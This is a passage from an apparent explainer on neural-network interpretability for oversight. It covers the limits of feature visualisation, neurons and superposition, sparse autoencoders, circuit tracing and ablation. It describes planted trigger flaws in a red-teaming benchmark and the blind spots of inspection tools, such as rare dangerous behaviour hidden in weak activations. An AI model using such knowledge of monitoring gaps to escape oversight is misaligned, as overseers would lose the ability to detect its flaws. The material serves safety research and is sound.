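Feature visualisations can fail to predict even a weighted sum of two pixels. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, then 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but for the image (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Fixing the image's length instead of bounding each pixel, as Erhan and colleagues did, would solve this case, but it would not guarantee correct predictions for a whole network, which is not a weighted sum. Full guarantees exist only for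 trivial cases, such as a constant or a straight line with one input. Someone who already knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next can at least tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

These results concern the worst case and do not mean that the pictures usually mislead. Borowski and colleagues' participants did far better than guessing. But ruling out a hidden danger requires covering the worst case, and the theorems show that an overseer cannot do that with extreme images alone.

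### Finding planted flaws

An overseer needs to find out what is wrong with a network, and predicting activations is only a step towards that. Researchers can test this directly by planting a flaw and checking whether the tools reveal it. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared visualisations of normal networks with those of networks trained to behave abnormally. The methods tested picked out starkly abnormal networks but did poorly on subtler ones, and they often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour.

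Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used human participants in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to make 12 specific mistakes, each in response to a trigger. For example, a smiley face pasted into any photograph made the network answer "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene could make it answer "cicada". Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it a jelly-bean texture.

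The researchers then used nine methods to generate images that might reveal each trigger. They divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each flaw, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. The 2017 version of feature visualisation, which constructs an image by adjusting a sum of waves (the Fourier basis), was among the least successful. A version that used a small network to draw the image was among the best. Both versions maximised the class score, so the poor result seems to come from how the 2017 method constructs its images, not from maximising an activation. The other leading methods looked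 for patches that would change the network's answer when pasted into a photograph.

Images for the ten inner neurons that most affected the wrong answer helped less than images for the answer itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the images showed features unrelated to the flaw.

The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, highlighting the trigger in photographs that already contained one. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

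It is hard to say how these scores would carry over to real faults. An overseer would have no list of eight options to choose from, and planted flaws should be easier to find because they tend to create unusually strong associations. But the triggers that were ordinary objects, such as the fork, worked on only 31% to 43% of images. With only 12 flaws, the details of each one also matter. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest on the same benchmark that produced new methods and a record score, but helping people to diagnose the flaws reliably remained difficult.

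### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of these results and still find the method useful. They can treat a picture as a suggestion of what a channel might detect, which other evidence has to confirm, as photographs did for InceptionV1's fur channel. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using feature visualisations to explore but not to confirm.

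None of the experiments tested this use directly. In the experiment with covered photographs, people typically answered within 4 to 9 seconds, whereas a researcher may spend hours on one channel and follow its connections to others. A picture that is a poor guide for quick predictions could still give a researcher an idea worth testing.

Fel and colleagues make a related defence. They attribute the method's poor record partly to unrealistic images and partly to researchers using feature visualisations alone, and argue that combining them with other tools can reduce confirmation bias. There is little evidence so far that combining helps. In the 2021 experiment, a mixture of photographs and optimised images helped no more than either type alone. In the search for planted flaws, the group that saw images from all nine methods did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

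A better reason to keep generating images is that an optimised image might reveal a trigger that appears in none of the photographs in the collection. This advantage matters most for dangers that ordinary testing misses. The comparisons with photographs could not measure it because all their test images were natural. The experiments with planted flaws did test it, and some generated images gave people useful clues, though those from the 2017 method mostly did not.

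## Does each neuron stand for one thing?

An inspector who labels a channel "fur" or "floppy ear" assumes that it detects one thing. According to the Distill article *Curve Detectors*, researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. The Distill researchers already knew of neurons that did not seem to detect just one thing, and much later work on inspection has tried to work around these neurons. In October 2026, one of the Distill researchers argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

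### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. (Researchers here call a whole channel of an image network a neuron.) The most famous is number 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used it as an example in *Zoom In*. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which an inspector can't consider one at a time.

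*Zoom In* also suggested where some polysemantic neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread this signal over several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a car neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it saved the network space. The network rarely needs those neurons for cars and dogs at the same moment, so it could store "car" as a pattern across them, and a later layer could read the pattern back out.

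### Three features in two numbers

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has room for only two numbers but needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

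| Active features | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. If two are active, each comes back at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme works well if the features rarely coincide. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.7% of inputs. If the network instead stored A and B exactly and ignored C, it would make a mistake on the 5% of inputs where C is active. By this count, superposition makes fewer mistakes whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

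Neither stored number has a meaning of its own. The first changes with all three features, much as neuron 55 changes with both cats and cars. Larger layers have far more room to store features this way, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in this example. If networks do store features this way, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, so an inspector who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others.

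### Untangling features with a sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, whose learned dictionary of features usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The autoencoder's first half takes the layer's activations x and calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

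|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the real activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

In the three-feature example, suppose the stored numbers are (1, 0) and the dictionary contains the directions of A, B and C. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce the numbers exactly, but so do strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The reconstruction loss is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second. The penalty therefore favours the simpler and correct answer, that only A is active.

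But the penalty also makes features come out too weak. With λ = 0.2 and only A active, the loss is smallest when A's strength is 0.9, not 1. At this λ, any feature active alone comes out 0.1 too weak, and one with a true strength below 0.1 disappears.

Real autoencoders leave much more than this unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted into its residual stream, so that later layers receive the autoencoder's copy instead of the original. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied "This seems true to me", though he thought the conversion into computing power was difficult and still guessed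 that the autoencoders could be useful. An overseer has more reason to worry, because the missing part is unlabelled and could contain what they are looking for.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. Shafran, Geiger and Geva write in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that autoencoders often do poorly in causal evaluations, which test whether features drive a model's output.

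Researchers accepted these drawbacks because single neurons in language models looked hopeless to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scored the interpretability of a small model's neurons and an autoencoder's features on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

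### A new explanation of the old examples

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the classic examples of superposition were mistakes, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, describes how his team reached this conclusion. Older feature visualisation took shortcuts to a high activation. Because ImageNet contains so many animals, whiskers and fur appeared in the images and made the neuron look like an animal detector. The team adjusted the algorithm to follow the path by which real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for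 what suppresses it most. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats excited the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The response to flames is good evidence for the new label, because we would expect it from a V-shape detector but not from a cat-and-car detector.

The dog neurons turned out to have a similar explanation. According to 高, the team traced the circuit, switched parts of it off, and concluded that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both a car seen from the front and a dog looking into the lens fit that description. The optimised images had all shown dogs because the training data contains many more dogs than cars. If the network had stored "car" in an unrelated place, some later neuron should read that combination back out, and Cammarata says none does. He and Olah found this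 circuit in 2019, and he knows of no other published example.

One circuit was thin evidence for a general principle, so losing it matters, but the loss does not show that superposition never happens. Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from training new networks. InceptionV1's last layer originally had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He attributes this to the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were. He trained networks with the same model size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

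He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that responded to strange mixtures.

高 describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream that could carry information around it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One detected curves and rings, which had previously been split among ten detectors for different angles, and two detected circles.

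The result counts against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures. It is a weaker test of superposition as the three-feature example describes it, because superposition helps only with features that are seldom active. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so a network short of space would gain little by overlapping them. A layer that must store thousands of rare facts would be a better test.

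The 99% to 100% figure also measures whether neurons look interpretable to the researchers, and Colin and colleagues' experiments showed that this impression can be unreliable.

### How a neuron might come to respond to "do it yourself"

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In 2023, he and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable even by their most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, gave a very different result:

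| Estimated share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two sides as separate "poles", each with its own role. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums. It passes one through a gate, a function that turns strongly negative sums into almost zero, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate gives 2 and the other sum is 3, the activation is 6, and if the other sum is −3, it is −6. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

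He explains most of the remaining oddities by recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then extend to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", spread to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, and watching the neuron during training shows the order of the steps, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

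The difference matters to an inspector because, if neurons grow this way, knowing one meaning gives a hint about where to look for others. But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. 高's illustration goes from rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. A fair test would give researchers some groups of inputs that real neurons respond to and some random groups, and count how often they find a sensible chain in each. Méloux and colleagues call for this kind of comparison with alternative explanations across interpretability.

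### Doubts about the essay, and Cammarata's reply

The essay drew much praise, and one OpenAI researcher called it an important moment in the history of science. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports Nanda's view that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

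Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He accepted that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter, and said technical results on language models would follow. Those results can at least partly address Potts's complaint about a hunch. Nanda's objection is harder to answer with better labels, because someone could know what every neuron detects and still not understand what thousands of them do together.

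### Switching neurons off and predicting when they fire

The technical results appeared on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who include Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many of the neurons belong to groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. The researchers tested three ways in which neurons could be a bad unit to study.

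The model depends mostly on neurons' strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, rather than on many weak ones. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero each time the model ran, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

Second, each neuron might have too many functions to describe briefly. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons, and others with rare extra modes, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally relates to tornadoes.

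Third, the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language, and the team then tested what other models could do with the descriptions:

- **Detection.** A judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where it fires strongly. Putting these estimates in place of the switched-off neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If switching it off added 10 units of loss and a perfect simulation could remove 8, this would mean removing about 5.8.
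- **Writing.** Text written to match the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better evidence than a judgement that a neuron looks clean. The detection score is less impressive than it sounds, though, because random text is an easy comparison. Almost anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be harder. Even 95% accuracy can leave many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is 95% accurate both on those passages and on the rest. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 49,950. The writing test, like feature visualisation, does not show what else might activate the neuron.

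testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the results came from. The post suggests testing the method on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models behave oddly, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Overseers worry most about unusual inputs like these, and a high score on ordinary text says little about them.

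### More neurons in larger models

The ablation result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no router.

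| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for one token. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days without a break to look through them, so the reading needs to be automated. This doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, since each neuron could still be easy to describe.

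The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' 7.8% depends on which neurons are counted. Their test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left intact a shared expert that handles every token. If the shared expert's neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same limit.

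In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. A simple clustering algorithm sorted them almost as well. Inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Even at 18%, neurons compare well with sparse autoencoders. If doubling a model's training compute lowered its loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to cutting that compute by almost a factor of two. Bushnaq estimated a factor of ten or more for an autoencoder. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different parts of different models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those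 of sparse autoencoders.

### What a neuron adds to the model's calculation

Most research on polysemantic neurons is about what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron contributes when it fires. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" both times (the tool is John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", so an inspector who relied on it would miss what the neuron does.

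Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique for turning a model's internal numbers into words, to read what neurons add. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

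The 1% figure suggests that most neurons are simpler than their inputs make them look. But it doesn't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic in the older sense, because the John neuron passes this test. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would also pass, since it never adds both at once. An overseer who knows a neuron's contribution knows what it will do if it fires, but still needs to know when it will fire.

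In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tried using selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons, which needed no extra training, generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because many more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can also be right about neurons, but researchers would still need something like an autoencoder for the stream that connects them.

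### What counts as "one thing"?

Every percentage in this debate depends on how broadly researchers define a job. Neuron 55 has two jobs if the categories are cats and cars, but one if the category is V shapes. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages has one job or two, depending on whether researchers count each language separately. Counting poles separately also makes a model look less polysemantic, because a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two single-job poles instead of one polysemantic neuron.

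Weak activations make an even larger difference. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With invented numbers, 1,000 of its activations might look like this:

| Subject of the text | Number of activations | Typical strength | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Other voyages | 170 | 3 | 510 |
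| Steam engines and similar technology | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |

The Titanic accounts for only a quarter of the neuron's total activation, but an inspector who looked only at the strongest 3% of activations would see a neuron that responds to nothing else. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd, so it is reasonable to focus on the extremes when explaining a model's usual behaviour. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related subjects, and that among strong activations the share of sensible groupings is closer to 97%, though his samples are small. He thinks the exact score matters less than why things share a neuron.

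*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly linked to a concept consistently responded to other concepts too, but each concept tended to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. A moderate activation may therefore mean something different from a strong one, and an inspector who discards moderate activations could lose that meaning.

Such a mistake would barely show up in the average loss if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and its weak activations control something dangerous on one token in 100,000, where removing them adds 10 to the loss. Those rare tokens would raise the average by 0.0001, or 0.005%, which is far too little to notice within a total increase of 2.9%.

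## How do researchers trace a computation through the network and check the result?

An overseer with correct labels for every neuron would still not know what a network does, because the same detectors can serve different purposes. In the toy stripe detector, the output neuron activates only when both edge channels respond, because it subtracts 1 from their total. If it subtracted nothing, it would activate for any edge, but the two channels would keep the same labels. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* splits reverse-engineering into two difficult jobs: understanding the neurons and understanding the weights that connect them. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them.

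### Reading a car detector's weights

Olah and colleagues read the incoming weights of InceptionV1's car detector, in layer mixed4c, and found that it responds to windows above wheels. The connection between two channels in such a network is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so researchers can display it as a picture. This table uses invented weights and reduces the grid to three rows.

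| Earlier detector | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 0 | +2 |

An upright car has windows at the top, bodywork in the middle and wheels at the bottom, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. An overturned car gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the detector misses it. Someone who knew only the label "car detector" would have no reason to expect this failure, and few photographs would reveal it. Researchers can test this reading of the weights by exchanging the top and bottom rows, which should produce a detector for overturned cars. Olah and colleagues argue that circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

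The curve detectors in layer mixed3b give an even clearer picture. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a curve of positive values, surrounded by values that are slightly negative or near zero. The later detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at every point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers used these ideas to build artificial curve detectors from scratch, which responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and angles. This is a demanding check because researchers must understand the circuit well enough to choose the weights themselves. But a rebuilt circuit can still omit something, and Olah and colleagues saw many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

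To interpret a weight, researchers must also correctly label the neurons it connects. When Cammarata decided that the "dog" neurons fed by the car detector actually detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, the interpretation of that circuit changed, although every weight stayed the same.

### A graph for one prompt

Weights are harder to read in a language model. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trace the computation for one prompt at a time. They produce an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output.

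Researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to read. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs instead of copying a set of activations, so its features represent steps in the computation. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

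In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study one prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder missed. The error terms guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

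The strength of each arrow in the graph is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later feature. When the attention patterns are held fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and the same weight, and an error term adds 0.5. The total input is 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4. The error term's share, an eighth of the total, is unexplained and can't be traced further back because error terms have no incoming arrows.

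Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least. They ignore the signs and express each arrow as a share of everything entering its target. In the example, "Texas" provides half the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" provides 60% of the input to "Texas", and "say Austin" provides 80% of the input to the final answer, this path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. A feature's influence is the sum of such products over every path to the answer. If A is the table of all the shares, the table of influences is

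B = A + A² + A³ + …

where the first term covers paths of one step, the next covers paths of two steps, and so on. Removing the least influential features typically makes a graph ten times smaller and costs about 20% of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness here is the share of input to the important parts of the graph that comes from features still in it.

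| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but more than 40% of the input then comes from outside the picture.

### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the whole association.

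The researchers computed the graph, read examples of text that activate each feature, and grouped related features by hand. One of the Texas features responds to text about the state's laws and government, but on this prompt only its link with Texas mattered. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". Other arrows go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

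The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model to check it. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because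 they fit less naturally into this circuit.

Effects on the answer are more convincing than effects on other features, because the researchers hold the model's earlier layers at chosen values during an intervention, so some changes inside those layers agree with the graph automatically. They also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps deserve less trust than short ones.

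### A quarter of the prompts, and later improvements

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and only a partial picture even then. Some of the computation appears only as error terms, which stand for whatever the features don't capture. When a request for malware was written in garbled text, almost everything at the garbled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where a model answers because something suppressed the feature that would have stopped it. For example, features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature that is otherwise on by default. The researchers warn that if their method finds no problem, this is only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

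Many other failures came from the fixed attention patterns. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The original graph showed that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) showed how to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes a score for how much one token should draw on another by multiplying information from both. If researchers rewrite the information from each token as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, and they can see which pairs matter.

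In this case, the heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the input to selected heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of Sally. They also found that a "correct answer" feature draws attention to the right option in a multiple-choice question. However, because they used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, the steps through MLP layers no longer add up neatly and may hold only for the prompt studied. The method also does not automatically show why a head did not attend to the other tokens.

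The tools have become easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, reports that several groups have built their own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Interpreting the graph still takes people much longer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also accepts images, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit.

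Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether artificially changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

### Switching parts off

Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Researchers can remove a circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears, or remove everything else and check whether it survives. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores these separately, as necessity and faithfulness. Suppose a model scores 10 on a task, and 2 when researchers disable all the parts under study. If it scores 6 with only the circuit disabled, the circuit's necessity is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. If it scores 8 with only the circuit working, its faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The circuit alone can therefore recover three-quarters of the lost performance, but the other parts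 can recover half of it without the circuit.

A low faithfulness score shows that the circuit is not enough. A low necessity score is harder to interpret, because models can compensate for damage. *GIM* (2025) traces one form of this self-repair to attention. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if two tokens carry the same fact and each has a weight of 0.5, blocking either one raises the other's weight to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, even though both tokens mattered. Kamath and colleagues probably saw something similar with Aunt Sally. They had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting.

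The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. Zero is a common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently neutral. If a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can instead use the neuron's average activation, its activation on another input, or a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats a test as evaluating both the circuit and the replacement rule.

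*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studies GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and concludes that neither a drop in performance after removing a head nor the lack of one is convincing alone. Researchers must confirm that their code removes what they intended, and use a measure that still has room to fall. They also need to compare the head with similar heads on data they did not use to choose it, because the head with the largest drop out of 144 may rank first partly by chance.

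### Swapping activations and causal scrubbing

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features is a version of this. Patching can refute a claim about what a part of the model represents. If the model had still answered "Austin" after a sufficiently strong swap, the "Texas" features could not have determined which capital it named.

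A successful swap is less conclusive, because changing an answer doesn't prove that researchers have found how the model usually produces it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that swapping part of an activation can change behaviour by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. It also cites a finding that the layer where such experiments locate a fact doesn't reliably indicate the best layer for editing that fact.

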